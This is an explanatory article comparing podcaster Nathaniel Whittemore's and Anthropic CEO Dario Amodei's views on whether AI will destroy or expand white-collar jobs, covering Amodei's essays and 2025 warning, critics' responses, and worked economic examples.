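# Nathaniel Whittemore on Dario Amodei, Anthropic and AI job loss

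## Whittemore's show and Amodei's October 2024 essay

Nathaniel Whittemore, often called NLW, is an entrepreneur who hosts *The AI Daily Brief*, a podcast and video show about artificial intelligence. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. Both expect AI to change office work a great deal. Amodei has warned since May 2025 that it could wipe out many entry-level white-collar jobs in fields such as law, finance, consulting and technology. Whittemore argues that AI will expand work in the long run, after a painful transition, and he has closely followed Anthropic's changing message on the subject. In an essay published in October 2024, before those warnings, Amodei gave jobs only a few paragraphs.

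### The show and the company behind it

Whittemore came to AI from technology media and start-ups. According to AI Engineer's speaker profile, *Nathaniel Whittemore (NLW)*, he studied history at Northwestern University, edited a publication on social entrepreneurship for the petition site Change.org, worked at the education investor Learn Capital and then hosted *The Breakdown*, a daily show on cryptocurrency. He launched his AI show in 2023 as *The AI Breakdown*. Every's *How a Top Podcaster Rides the AI Wave* (2024) described it as a top-ranked AI podcast on the technology charts. By mid-2026, the podcast database Rephonic listed 919 episodes in its entry for *The AI Daily Brief*.

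An episode of *The AI Daily Brief* usually opens with headlines and moves on to one main discussion. In an episode on forecasts of human-level AI, Whittemore first reported that Google's AI chief had said the company had no plans to put advertising in its Gemini chatbot. He relies heavily on other people's remarks, and that episode included some by Amodei and by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Whittemore describes the show as covering new creative tools, possible disruption to work and whole industries, and the risk that advanced AI poses to human survival. AI's effect on jobs was therefore one of the show's subjects well before Amodei made news by discussing it.

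Whittemore called himself a "builder–operator" in an interview for McKinsey's *The Committed Innovator* (2026), and he does not regard himself as a journalist. He described the show, which comes out six days a week, as his own reading and selection of the news. His other company, Superintelligent, advises businesses on AI. It began in October 2023 with video tutorials that taught employees to use AI tools. Whittemore changed the product after finding that people who knew how to use the tools often did not know what to use them for. Superintelligent now sells "agent readiness audits". An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by itself. The company's voice agents interview staff across a client's whole workforce, whereas a human consultant would have time to interview only a sample. According to AI Engineer's *Superintelligent*, clients also get a roadmap and a comparison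 with a database of other uses of AI.

This work gives Whittemore a close view of how slowly companies change. Many of the clients he described to McKinsey had stalled a year or two into their AI plans because their data was in poor order, one department was far ahead of another, or nobody had written down how the work was done. Still, he expects workforces to mix "digital and human employees". He has kept Superintelligent from mapping existing work processes because he thinks AI agents will find their own ways of working and will not copy the human ones for long.

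Whittemore also earns money when companies adopt AI. He calls the podcast "the funnel for Superintelligent", and it carries corporate sponsors. The advertising marketplace BuySellAds lists it among publications that reach early adopters who want to bring AI into their organisations. Amodei has a similar interest because Anthropic sells AI. These interests don't show that either man's forecasts are wrong, but they are a reason to pay more attention when he says something that could hurt his own business.

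### Amodei's case for optimism

Amodei has a doctorate in biophysics from Princeton. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* introduced him as a former vice president of research at OpenAI, where he worked on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei's Vision*, a commentator's blog post, he and his sister Daniela left OpenAI in 2021 to co-found Anthropic. Anthropic does a lot of research on the dangers of AI, and Amodei had a reputation for caution, even gloom.

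Amodei set out to correct that impression in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He wrote that he concentrates on the risks because they are the only thing standing between humanity and a very good future, and he gave four reasons for having said so little about that future before. He thinks market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, while what people do now can change the risks, so effort spent on the risks makes more difference. An AI executive who praises AI sounds like a propagandist, and Amodei thinks it is "bad for your soul" to spend too much time promoting your own product. He dislikes company leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. He also finds that the few people who discuss radical AI futures tend to use a science-fiction tone, with talk of uploaded minds and space travel, which puts most readers off.

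Amodei wrote the essay anyway because he thinks fear is not enough to motivate people. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he said he had wanted to offer "something inspiring to fight for", which he thought both AI's enthusiasts and its safety advocates had failed to do.

Amodei's argument depends on his definition of "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can use everything a person working remotely can use: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. It can complete tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own, asking questions when it needs to, as a good employee would. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. Its owners can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate tasks or together. Amodei calls this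 a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer, and he devoted the essay to the five to ten years after its arrival. The definition reads much like a job description for an office worker, so it raises the question of employment long before Amodei discusses it.

Amodei does not think such a system would transform everything at once. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics, meaning the extra output from one more unit of something. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and extra intelligence likewise helps little where something else is scarce. Cells take time to grow, data may not exist, some systems are too chaotic to predict, laws and habits change slowly, and physics sets hard limits. He expects AI to find ways around many of these obstacles over time, but never all of them.

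Amodei applies this most fully to biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks talent limits the pace of these discoveries more than money or laboratory time does. For example, biologists had known of CRISPR, a bacterial immune mechanism, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent. At ten times the usual pace, biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He stops at ten because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time regardless of the researcher's intelligence; he is very sceptical that a century of progress could happen in a single year.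 The advances he expects include the end of most cancer and a human lifespan of about 150 years, though he says he has no rigorous method for predicting them.

Amodei is less confident about society than about science. He applies the same reasoning to neuroscience, the second of his five areas, as to biology, and expects cures for most mental illness. He is hopeful but unsure about economic development. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in poor countries, but he concedes that automation could make it harder for countries with little industry to develop. On peace and governance, he sees no strong reason why AI should favour democracy, and he wants democratic countries to secure a lead in the technology so that they can set the terms. He calls the fifth area, work and meaning, more difficult than the others.

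### The passage on work

Amodei separates the worry about whether life will have meaning when AI does everything better from the worry about how people will make a living. He is less troubled by the question of meaning, because most people are not the best in the world at anything and do not seem to mind. He enjoys video games and swimming, which earn him nothing, and he thinks meaning comes mainly from other people.

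Amodei addresses the economic worry in stages. At first, AI does most of a job but not all of it. If AI handles 90% of the tasks, the remaining 10% limits how much gets done, and the person who does it becomes far more productive. For example, if a job consists of ten equally long tasks and AI takes over nine, the worker can spend the whole week on the tenth and get through ten times as many cases. Amodei expects pay to rise and new jobs to form around what AI does well, until the 10% has grown enough "to continue to employ almost everyone".

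That last step needs more support than Amodei gives it. If one worker can handle ten times as many cases, an employer will keep ten workers only if customers want something like ten times the output, or if enough new tasks turn up. That may happen in some trades, but in others the employer will keep one worker and let nine go. Amodei does not discuss which trades would keep their workers, and Whittemore would build his own argument on this question in 2026.

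In the next stage, AI is better than people at everything, but people still have work because of comparative advantage. This principle from trade theory holds that two parties gain when each does the work for which it gives up the least other work, even if one of them is better at every task. In an invented example, an AI system can write 100 reports or hold 10 client meetings in an hour, while a person can write one report or hold five meetings. The AI gives up ten reports for each meeting it holds, and the person gives up only a fifth of one, so the two produce most if the person takes the meetings. Amodei adds the condition that AI must remain expensive or inefficient at some tasks, or that humans and AI must draw on different resources. He also thinks people will keep an edge in physical work for a significant time. For these reasons, he expects the human economy to continue to make sense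 even "a little past" the arrival of powerful AI.

Amodei writes that in the long run AI will become "so broadly effective and so cheap" that the argument from comparative advantage no longer holds. He does not explain the mechanism, but the same figures show how it could work. If an hour of the AI's time costs $200 and covers ten meetings, the person's five meetings are worth up to $100. If the price of that hour falls to $1, the same five meetings are worth up to 50 cents, and the person can no longer live on that work despite still having a comparative advantage in it.

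Amodei leaves open what should replace wages. He suggests that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, might be a small part of the answer. AI systems might run a capitalist economy of their own and distribute resources to people by some standard derived from human values. Or people might stay economically useful in a way that current economic models don't include. He takes some comfort from civilisation's earlier shifts from hunting to farming and from feudalism to industry, and he admits that this section of the essay is short because he lacks clear answers.

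He does not say when one stage would give way to the next. If powerful AI could arrive by 2026, and the ordinary economy continues only a little beyond that, the comfortable period might last only a few years. He also does not ask who would lose work first, or how people would live while old jobs shrank faster than new ones grew. Those questions became prominent with his warning in May 2025.

### Whittemore's October 2024 episode

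In *Is AI Optimism In the Air?* (October 2024), Whittemore presented Amodei's essay as the leading example of a "growing shift toward AI optimism". The episode's published description lists advances in biology, neuroscience, the reduction of poverty, and governance, which are the first four of Amodei's five areas, but omits the fifth, work. The description is only a few lines long, so Whittemore may well have touched on jobs on air, but he did not use them to promote the episode. The description ends with the question of whether AI could truly transform society for the better and does not include his answer.

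It names no other sign of the shift. One obvious candidate is "The Intelligence Age", a hopeful essay by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which A-OK's podcast episode *"The Intelligence Age" by Sam Altman* dates to 23 September 2024. That December, in The AI Daily Brief's *The Most Important AI Essays of 2024*, Whittemore picked three pieces that "helped explain the state of the industry": Amodei's essay and two pieces by Altman, "The Intelligence Age" and a *Washington Post* article on AI and democracy.

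It is unclear from the description whether Whittemore found it significant that a company known for safety research was making the hopeful case, but other commentators did. e-Discovery Team contrasted Amodei, a scientist with a reputation for gloom, with Altman, a salesman who often makes similar predictions. The newsletter Transformer found the essay notably more grounded than other scenarios of its kind. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #86* (October 2024), thought it mostly good but objected that Amodei takes for granted the hardest part, getting powerful AI to do what people want, and then pictures life going on much as before. Amodei had acknowledged that he was describing a world in which everything goes right, and by his account most people might eventually have no way to earn a living even in that world.

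## Amodei's May 2025 warning and Whittemore's response

On 28 May 2025, the news site Axios published an interview in which Amodei predicted heavy job losses among office workers within a few years, and gave figures. By contrast, "Machines of Loving Grace" had described early stages in which almost everyone stays employed, and had given no dates for what would follow.

### What Amodei told Axios

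According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Amodei said that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The five years end in May 2030, so the forecast could still come true. But Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's own head of economics argued in July 2026 that AI had not materially raised US unemployment.

Amodei said that this could happen but attached no probability to it, and the interview contains no model or data from which the figures follow. The American labour force had about 170 million people in 2025, and a little over 4% of them were unemployed. A rise to 10% would put roughly 10 million more people out of work, and a rise to 20% about 27 million more. Losing half of entry-level office jobs would be unlikely to account for 27 million people, so the top of his range implies that experienced workers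 would lose their jobs too, or that the damage would spread to the rest of the economy.

Axios set out the steps by which Amodei and others feared this would happen. AI companies keep improving their models until they match or beat people at more and more tasks. The US government says little, because it worries about losing ground to China or frightening workers, and most Americans pay little attention. Then, almost overnight, business leaders see how much they could save. They stop creating new jobs, stop filling jobs when people leave, and finally replace their remaining staff with AI agents. By Axios's account, all of this was already under way except the sudden change by employers, which was still a prediction.

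Beginners would suffer first in this sequence because companies can stop hiring without dismissing anyone, which hurts people who have not yet found a job. Axios cited Aneesh Raman, a LinkedIn executive, who had warned that AI was breaking the bottom rungs of the career ladder. His examples included junior software developers and the first-year lawyers who used to learn their trade by reviewing documents.

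In May 2025 there was little evidence for a sudden shift to automation. Anthropic's own research showed that people were using its models mainly to augment their work rather than automate it, though Amodei expected companies to move towards automation in "as little as a couple of years or less". Axios listed recent cuts of 6,000 jobs at Microsoft, 1,500 at Walmart and 500 at the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, but quoted only CrowdStrike as blaming AI. Those 8,000 jobs were a tiny fraction of the millions in the forecast. Axios had better evidence of what employers wanted. Its reporters had spoken to scores of chief executives, all of whom were trying to work out when AI could displace workers at scale. Axios itself required managers to explain why AI could not do a job before it approved a new hire.

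Amodei accused AI companies and the government of "sugar-coating" the risk to jobs. Other AI executives had told Axios privately that they shared his fear, but he agreed to speak on the record because he thought the people who make the technology have a duty to be honest about it. He described a future he considered quite possible, in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year and a fifth of people have no job. He also argued that ordinary people have leverage in a democracy partly because the economy depends on their work, and that inequality will become frightening if that stops being true.

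Amodei's first remedy was to warn people, which would give them time to reconsider their careers. Anthropic had also created a council of economic advisers and an Economic Index, which tracks how people in different occupations use Claude. Axios drew further proposals from its conversations with Anthropic and others: teaching workers to use AI in their current jobs to slow displacement, briefing members of Congress, and retraining people who lose their jobs. Amodei expected that the response would eventually have to include taxes "on people like me", and perhaps specifically on AI companies.

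The most specific idea was a "token tax", named after the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure use of their models. Each time a company earned money from its model, the government would take perhaps 3% of the revenue and redistribute it. Axios wrote that this could raise trillions of dollars if AI advanced as fast as Amodei expected. At 3%, however, raising $1 trillion would take about $33 trillion in AI sales, more than the output of the American economy in 2025. Spread over ten years, that would still be over $3 trillion a year. The tax could therefore support large numbers of unemployed people only if AI companies already accounted for a large part of the economy.

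### The charge that the warning was marketing

The interview spread quickly. Morris (2025), in *Anthropic CEO warns AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs*, repeated the figures in *Fortune* the same morning and noted that Anthropic had just released Claude 4. Amodei had spoken to Axios after a day on stage promoting what his products could do, and the podcast Everyday AI asked whether he was just "trying to pump his company's newly released tools". The suspicion is reasonable, because employers who believe AI can do the work of half their junior staff could decide to buy it to save money.

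Romero (2025), in *The AI Job Apocalypse Is Always Nigh*, also wrote of people "selling the predictions", but his main complaint was moral, and his reply to the AI companies was "Then stop." He argued that if Amodei believes his product will do this much harm, he has a duty to prevent it or at least compensate for it, and that a warning does neither.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, suspected a different motive. At a trade show in Paris on 11 June, he said he disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei says, as Fortune (2025) reported, and accused him of thinking AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Huang had his own interest, since Nvidia sells chips to many AI companies and would lose business if fear of AI led to strict limits on who could develop it.

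Amodei had expected the charge of hype. He told Axios that sceptics should ask themselves, "what if they're right?", and that workers would be a little better off if the warning reached them. He pointed out that the token tax was not in his economic interest. He answered objections like Romero's by saying that nobody can stop the train by stepping in front of it, but people can steer it by ten degrees. He was angrier about Huang's accusation that he wanted to control the industry, which he called an "outrageous lie" in an interview that Fortune (2025) covered on 1 August. He said that his father's death was why he felt such urgency about AI's benefits, and that he resented the label "doomer".

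A salesman could also ask "what if they're right?", so the question does not clear Amodei of the charge. The proposed tax is better evidence that he meant what he said, because it would take a share of Anthropic's revenue, but he risks little by proposing it when Congress is not about to pass it. Employment figures up to 2030 can show whether the forecast is correct, whatever his motives were.

### What Whittemore made of it

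Whittemore had covered AI and jobs several times before the warning, but the surviving episode descriptions reveal little about his own forecast. In *AI and Jobs Disruption*, he discussed a *New York Times* opinion article of 13 January 2025 and a *Financial Times* article. The episode's description is undated and does not give his view. In *Which Jobs Will AI Disrupt Most?*, he went through Anthropic's Economic Index when it was new. That description leaves open whether fears of job loss are overblown or the change is coming faster than expected.

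Published highlights of a third episode, The AI Daily Brief's *How AI Is Already Changing Jobs*, are more informative, although they are notes and not a transcript. According to these notes, a company that saves money with AI may spend the savings on people. For example, it could let AI agents handle most customer enquiries and use the money to offer a better human service for the rest. Communication, empathy and taste become more valuable as machines make knowledge easy to obtain, and the ability to direct and judge work becomes more important as employees start managing AI agents.

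The show did not devote a main episode to Amodei's warning. No episode title from 28 May to 29 June names Amodei or his forecast, though Whittemore may have discussed the interview among the headlines. The episode descriptions do not show him accepting or rejecting the figure of one half, the unemployment range or the five-year limit, or taking a side on whether Amodei was advertising. His views on the assumptions behind the forecast are easier to establish.

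The day after the interview, Whittemore published an episode of The AI Daily Brief called *Is AI Already Shrinking Entry-Level Tech Jobs?* It drew on a report by the investment firm SignalFire, which found that entry-level roles at big technology companies had fallen by 25% in the past year and by more than half since 2019. By those figures, these roles had already fallen by about a third by 2023, before AI agents could do much office work, so AI cannot explain the whole decline. The episode's highlights also list smaller funding rounds, tighter budgets and fewer graduate programmes as causes. Young technology start-ups were 20% smaller than in 2020.

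According to the same highlights, AI changes jobs even where it does not eliminate them. Faster coding may create demand for more code, as wider roads attract more traffic, and better tools may lead managers to raise targets and become less patient about deadlines. The traffic comparison was an early version of the case for lasting human work that Whittemore made more fully the following March in The AI Daily Brief's *Why AI Actually Won't Take Your Job* (2026). In May 2025 it was only a suggestion that the amount of coding might grow, which could happen without any increase in the number of junior programmers.

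On 1 June, Whittemore read an essay by the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly on whether an "AI first" company has to replace its workers. The description gives Whittemore's answer, that the real opportunity lies in using AI to unlock new human potential and not in efficiency alone. He differed most from the Axios account in treating the outcome as a choice for a company's leaders. In that account, competition and the prospect of savings push nearly every employer towards replacing workers. Whittemore would be right if companies that use AI to do more win customers from those that only cut costs. If customers mostly want the lowest price, a company that chooses to keep its staff may lose business to one that does not, and the jobs would be lost anyway.

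Whittemore's view of the speed of AI was close to Amodei's. In an episode on 13 June he argued that AI was moving faster and would change more than people expected, and that the next one or two years would decide which companies were ahead a decade later. Two weeks later he reported a survey in which the consultancy KPMG, one of the show's sponsors, found that large companies' full deployments of AI agents had tripled in one quarter. Someone with these views would have little reason to dismiss Amodei's claims about the technology as hype, but could still reject his forecast about jobs. Whittemore's advice to hurry also suited his business interests, since his company sells AI audits.

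Later that summer, in *The Latest AI Job Loss Predictions*, Whittemore covered a prediction by Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, that AI could eliminate half of all white-collar jobs in the United States. Farley's prediction went further than Amodei's, which applied only to entry-level jobs. The episode's description presents Farley as part of a trend of bosses outside Silicon Valley acknowledging what AI could do to their workforces. Ford does not sell AI models, so the charge that such warnings are advertising has much less force against Farley, although a chief executive may still want investors to expect lower wage bills.

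### New jobs and "corporate Ozempic"

Whittemore turned to job creation on 19 June with the AI Daily Brief episode *20+ New Jobs That AI Will Create*. Its highlights begin by conceding that AI was moving from assistants, which help a person with a task, to agents, which can take on broader and more complex work, and that companies had therefore begun to consider replacing whole categories of job. The heads of Shopify, Fiverr, Duolingo and Amazon were already discussing what this meant for their staff. The highlights call it a delusion to think that people will merely use AI and not be replaced by it. Whittemore often relays other people's opinions, so the wording may not be his, but the episode's description also accepts that AI might replace many existing roles.

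The episode also discussed Scott Galloway's description of AI as "corporate Ozempic". Galloway, a business professor and podcaster, meant that AI suppresses a company's urge to hire more people, much as the weight-loss drug suppresses appetite. Twitter and Meta had laid off staff and kept up their business, which encouraged other companies to look for growth without extra employees. Galloway expected the most talented workers to gain far more than everyone else. His comparison matches the early part of the sequence described in Axios, in which employers stop opening new posts well before they dismiss anyone. It also suggests that the first sign of displacement would be young people taking longer to find work, which would not show up in layoff counts.

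The episode contrasted these losses with new jobs that connect AI with human needs for trust, integration (fitting AI into the way a company works) and taste. The list probably came from the *New York Times*, which had just published 22 such jobs. Marketing AI Institute discussed that article on its own podcast and named some of the same roles. An AI assessor tests each new version of a model to check that improvements in one area have not made it worse in another. An AI trainer selects the best of a company's data and teaches the system to answer accurately from it. A personality director decides how a company's AI should come across to customers, for example as flattering, sardonic or grumpy, on the theory that its personality could become as much a part of the brand as the logo. Other roles included auditors who make AI systems' workings transparent and coordinators who manage several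 agents at once.

These jobs are plausible, but a list of titles doesn't show how many people would hold them. A company may need hundreds of junior analysts but only one personality director, and one team of assessors can test a model that thousands of employees use. Most of the roles also require judgement that people usually acquire in the junior posts Amodei expected to disappear. A graduate who has never reviewed contracts would struggle to audit an AI system that reviews them.

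## Whittemore's case that AI will expand work, early 2026

Amodei's broader objection to lists of new jobs is that AI could do those jobs as well. He made it on 26 January 2026 in "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on the dangers of powerful AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. But its section on jobs gives the reasoning that was missing from Amodei's Axios interview, and it is the best test of the optimistic case Whittemore made that spring.

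### Why Amodei expects AI to be different

Amodei starts with farming to show how labour markets usually absorb a new technology. Better ploughs made farmers more productive and raised their wages. Threshing machines and seed drills then took over parts of the job, and farmers did more of what was left. Amodei accepts that the Jevons paradox applies at this stage, meaning that using a resource more efficiently raises its total use because demand grows faster than the saving. Farm employment collapsed only when machines could do nearly everything. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, compared with a few per cent now, as people moved to factories and later to offices.

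Amodei would "bet pretty strongly against" AI following the same course, partly because it is advancing so quickly. Within two years, AI models went from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers, including some at Anthropic. Amodei concedes that speed by itself only makes the transition more painful. He sees AI's breadth as the bigger long-run problem. Junior jobs in finance, consulting and law call for similar general abilities, so a graduate shut out of one could normally try another, but AI affects all of them at once. A displaced farmer could find work running a factory machine because the machine needed an operator. Amodei calls AI a "general labor substitute for humans" because it increasingly matches people's general abilities, so it will also be good at whatever new jobs appear.

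He adds that AI seems to advance from lower levels of ability to higher ones. In programming it went from mediocre to very strong, and he fears that people of lower intellectual ability will lose out whatever their trade, a problem that retraining can't easily fix. AI companies also look for what their models can't do and train the next model to do it. This practice weakens Amodei's own reassurance of 2024, when he expected people to make a good living from the 10% of a job that AI could not yet do.

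Amodei thought powerful AI might be one or two years away, but he kept his range of one to five years for the loss of entry-level jobs because many companies adopt technology slowly. He also agreed that AI was probably not displacing workers yet.

Whittemore does not mention the essay in the descriptions of his four episodes dated 28 to 31 January. But on 24 January he had covered a study of which workers could best adapt to losing their jobs, and on 26 January his headlines included the argument over AI and jobs at the World Economic Forum in Davos. In March he made his own case that AI would expand work.

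### How much the layoffs prove

In "Why AI Actually Won't Take Your Job", an episode of The AI Daily Brief from 22 March 2026, Whittemore argued that people are wrong to ask whether AI will replace all jobs. He gave seven reasons, though he skipped six when counting aloud. Several concern the evidence to date, which he thinks people misread.

Whittemore began by objecting that white-collar jobs get attention as if no others mattered. In his view, the path from an expensive degree to a good office job was already failing, and AI is making people reconsider which careers they want. Some of the damage might be smaller than it looks because people will choose other work. Amodei doubts that physical jobs will stay safe for long, since AI can speed up the development of robots and then control them.

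Whittemore also thinks people read too much into recent layoffs. The payments company Block had cut 40% of its staff and at least partly blamed AI. Whittemore suspected a good deal of AI washing, which means blaming AI for layoffs that have other causes. He cited a survey of 1,000 hiring managers by the careers site Resume.org. Nearly 60% said they emphasise AI's role in layoffs because stakeholders react better to that than to an admission of money trouble. Only 9% said AI had fully replaced any roles. He also read from a Bloomberg opinion article that said investors punish a company for cutting jobs in response to problems but not for "proactive restructuring".

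He had given a detailed example nine days earlier, in The AI Daily Brief's *Pro-Worker AI* (2026). The software company Atlassian had just cut about 1,600 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, and its chief executive said AI had changed the skills and number of people it needed. Whittemore read out a different explanation, which a commentator had written before the cuts: Atlassian had overhired during the pandemic, its share price had fallen steeply, and it was generating almost no spare cash once the cost of paying staff in shares was counted. Whittemore called this an "extremely important" point that people tend to miss.

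The survey is a good reason to distrust companies' explanations, but it does not measure how many jobs AI has taken. A law firm that hires fewer trainees because AI reviews the documents has not fully replaced any role, so it would not be among the 9%. Evidence of AI washing also does not rebut Amodei, who had not claimed that AI had caused the current layoffs.

Whittemore's point about programming is more relevant to the forecast. AI had already changed how software engineers work, and many people assumed that other office jobs would change in the same way. He cited a study from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, which found that developers build and test AI agents mainly on programming, while most human work and economic value lie elsewhere. Code is also easier to train AI on because a program either passes its tests or fails them. Ivan Zhao, head of the software company Notion, wrote that nobody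 has an equally good way to check a strategy memo, in an essay that Whittemore read aloud in The AI Daily Brief's *Work in the Age of Infinite Agents* (2026). This is a reason to expect other professions to change later than programming, but a weaker reason to expect them not to change at all, because the study describes where developers had put their effort, and they can shift it to other kinds of work.

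His argument from history is less conclusive. Whittemore said that fears of mass unemployment from textile machinery, cash machines and spreadsheets had never come true in the way people expected. Amodei tells much the same history, but he thinks earlier machines left people with abilities to fall back on and AI may not.

Whittemore's final reason was that if unemployment did reach 15%, 20% or 30%, society would have to change so that people could take a full part in it without jobs. He pointed to the Democratic politicians Ro Khanna and Pete Buttigieg, who were already calling for a new social contract. This political prediction is optimistic, because people would have to win those changes just after losing their leverage, as Amodei worries they will.

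### Efficiency AI and opportunity AI

Whittemore is optimistic mainly because he sees capitalism as "radically expansionary". He thinks people's appetite for goods, services and experiences is practically unlimited. In the March episode of The AI Daily Brief, he quoted the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach to counter the belief that there is a fixed amount of work, and that any job a machine takes is therefore lost to people for good. Economists call this belief the lump-of-labour fallacy. Amodei says critics accused him of it in 2025, and his farming example is meant to show that he understands it.

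Whittemore distinguishes efficiency AI, where a company does the same with fewer people, from opportunity AI, where it uses AI to do more. The terms are his, although the machine-made transcript of the March episode appears to credit them to Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose remarks on layoffs Whittemore was discussing. In the earlier episode of The AI Daily Brief, on 13 March, Whittemore called the distinction "my heuristic" and reminded listeners that he had used it before. He accepts that companies will go through a phase of efficiency AI, but in the long run he expects those that give every employee a team of agents to beat those that replace their employees with agents.

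Whittemore offers his own business as evidence. He says more than 90% of his uses of AI are for things he could not do before. He now runs training programmes and a research service alongside the podcast. His example shows how much more a small company can produce with AI, but he does not say that he hired anyone to do the extra work.

Amodei makes almost the same distinction in his January essay, between "cost savings" and "innovation". He expects the market to produce both, and hopes AI companies can steer some customers towards innovation, which would give society more time to adjust. Whittemore thinks competition will push companies that way. Even if he is right about which companies win, employment might not grow. Suppose two firms of equal size share a market, and one uses opportunity AI to double its output with the same staff. If it takes all of its rival's customers, half the jobs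 in the market disappear, even though it dismissed nobody. Total employment holds up only if customers buy more than before.

Research that Whittemore presented on 13 March also casts doubt on whether competition will be enough. The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson divide new technology into five kinds and find that only one, technology that creates new tasks, is unambiguously good for workers. They give examples of AI that helps people do their jobs. One is an assistant that compares an electrician's photographs of faulty machinery with earlier faults, which halved the time spent on maintenance reports. They think such tools are too rare. Managers may prefer automation because it makes them less dependent on unionised workers, and a company that expects AI to replace its staff soon has little reason to buy tools for them. They say new tasks have offset automation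 in the past, which is why workers' share of national income rose during the first eight decades of the twentieth century. They want government to push AI in that direction through measures that include its spending on health and education.

Whittemore was sympathetic, and was especially interested in a proposal by Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, to encourage companies to reinvest their savings from AI in new jobs. He thought it might keep employers from stopping at efficiency AI. The incentive would hardly be necessary if competition were going to push employers beyond that stage quickly. He predicts who will win eventually, and a great many people could lose their jobs before then.

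He had some evidence that companies using AI were hiring. The same episode included a *Washington Post* editorial on a European Central Bank study of 5,000 firms, in which heavy users of AI were about 4% more likely to take on extra staff. On 22 March he put the finding more strongly, saying that the companies most inclined to use AI had created more jobs than they had lost. But growing firms may simply be more likely to buy AI, and the 4% figure, which compares some firms with others, leaves out any jobs their competitors lose as a result.

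### The painful transition

Whittemore is optimistic about the long run but thinks an "extremely painful, disruptive" period could come first. Textile machines enlarged the world economy but wiped out a class of artisans, and mechanised farming fed more people but uprooted whole communities. His view of the next few years is therefore close to Amodei's, though he gives no figure for job losses.

He spent much of the March episode of The AI Daily Brief on questions he considers more useful than whether AI will take all the jobs. He would start with tasks rather than whole jobs. Goldman Sachs had estimated that AI could automate 25% of work tasks in the United States, but that does not mean 25% of jobs will disappear. He quoted the economist Alex Imas, who argues that exposure to AI can even lead to more hiring and higher pay, depending on how many of a job's tasks AI can do and how strongly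 customers respond to lower prices.

Whittemore thought wages mattered more in the short and medium term than outright replacement. Clara Shih, who used to run AI at Salesforce, had described how people who lose their jobs compete for the remaining jobs in their field or take lower-paid work in another, pushing down pay in both. This is a large concession, because AI could increase the number of jobs, as Whittemore predicts, and still leave many people earning less.

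He also asked how small teams might become. If a project takes half the work it used to, or a hundredth, companies could stay the same size and produce far more, or they could shrink first and expand later. Companies that keep their staff may expect so much more of them that employees burn out. He thought companies should tell their employees how the gains will be shared, since the old understanding that pay rises with profits had broken down well before generative AI.

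Whittemore thinks help should go first to people who would struggle most to find other work. In January The AI Daily Brief had covered research that found that most highly exposed workers were fairly well placed to change jobs, but that 6.1 million were both highly exposed and poorly equipped to adapt. Women in clerical and administrative jobs made up a disproportionate share of that group.

Whittemore was scathing about the government's plans for retraining. In a framework for AI legislation published on 20 March, the White House had asked Congress to prepare the workforce by adding AI training to existing education and apprenticeship programmes, studying how AI changes tasks, and giving more support to land-grant universities, the public institutions founded to teach practical subjects. Whittemore called each of these fine, but said it was "absolute madness" to pretend that they added up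 to national retraining. He argued that an online course and a badge for a LinkedIn profile would not prepare anyone for a completely different kind of work. He offered no programme of his own and described the whole field as almost "bereft of ideas". This weakens his case, which depends on people being able to move into the new jobs.

### When lower prices create more work

Whittemore returned to demand on 10 May 2026 in an episode called "The New Jobs AI Will Create", using healthcare as an example. The argument depends on demand elasticity, which is how strongly the quantity people buy responds to a change in price. With an elasticity of 1, a small price cut leaves total spending unchanged. Above 1, people buy so much more that spending rises, and below 1 it falls.

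This example of the effect on jobs uses invented figures that are not Whittemore's. A clinic handles 1,000 visits a month, and each takes an hour of staff time. AI cuts that to half an hour, and the price of a visit falls by half. If the elasticity is constant over the price cut, the number of visits is multiplied by 2 raised to the power of the elasticity.

| Demand elasticity | Visits a month | Staff hours a month | Hours compared with before |
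|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 1,414 | 707 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2,828 | 1,414 | 1.41 |

Patients get more care in every row, but the clinic needs more staff time only in the last. Whittemore's claim that demand is unlimited is therefore not quite enough to show that AI will expand work. People may always want more of something without wanting enough more of this service, at the new price, to keep its workers busy. Spending the money they save on other things might create jobs, but those jobs could require different skills or be in another city.

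The example also favors his side by assuming that the price falls in proportion to staff time, which would happen only if all the clinic's other costs fell too. If staff account for half the cost and nothing else gets cheaper, halving their time cuts the price by only a quarter. The elasticity would then have to be about 2.4, rather than 1, to keep total hours unchanged. Insured patients also often pay little of the price themselves, so they may not respond much when it drops. On the other hand, a clinic with a long waiting list could fill its extra appointments without cutting prices.

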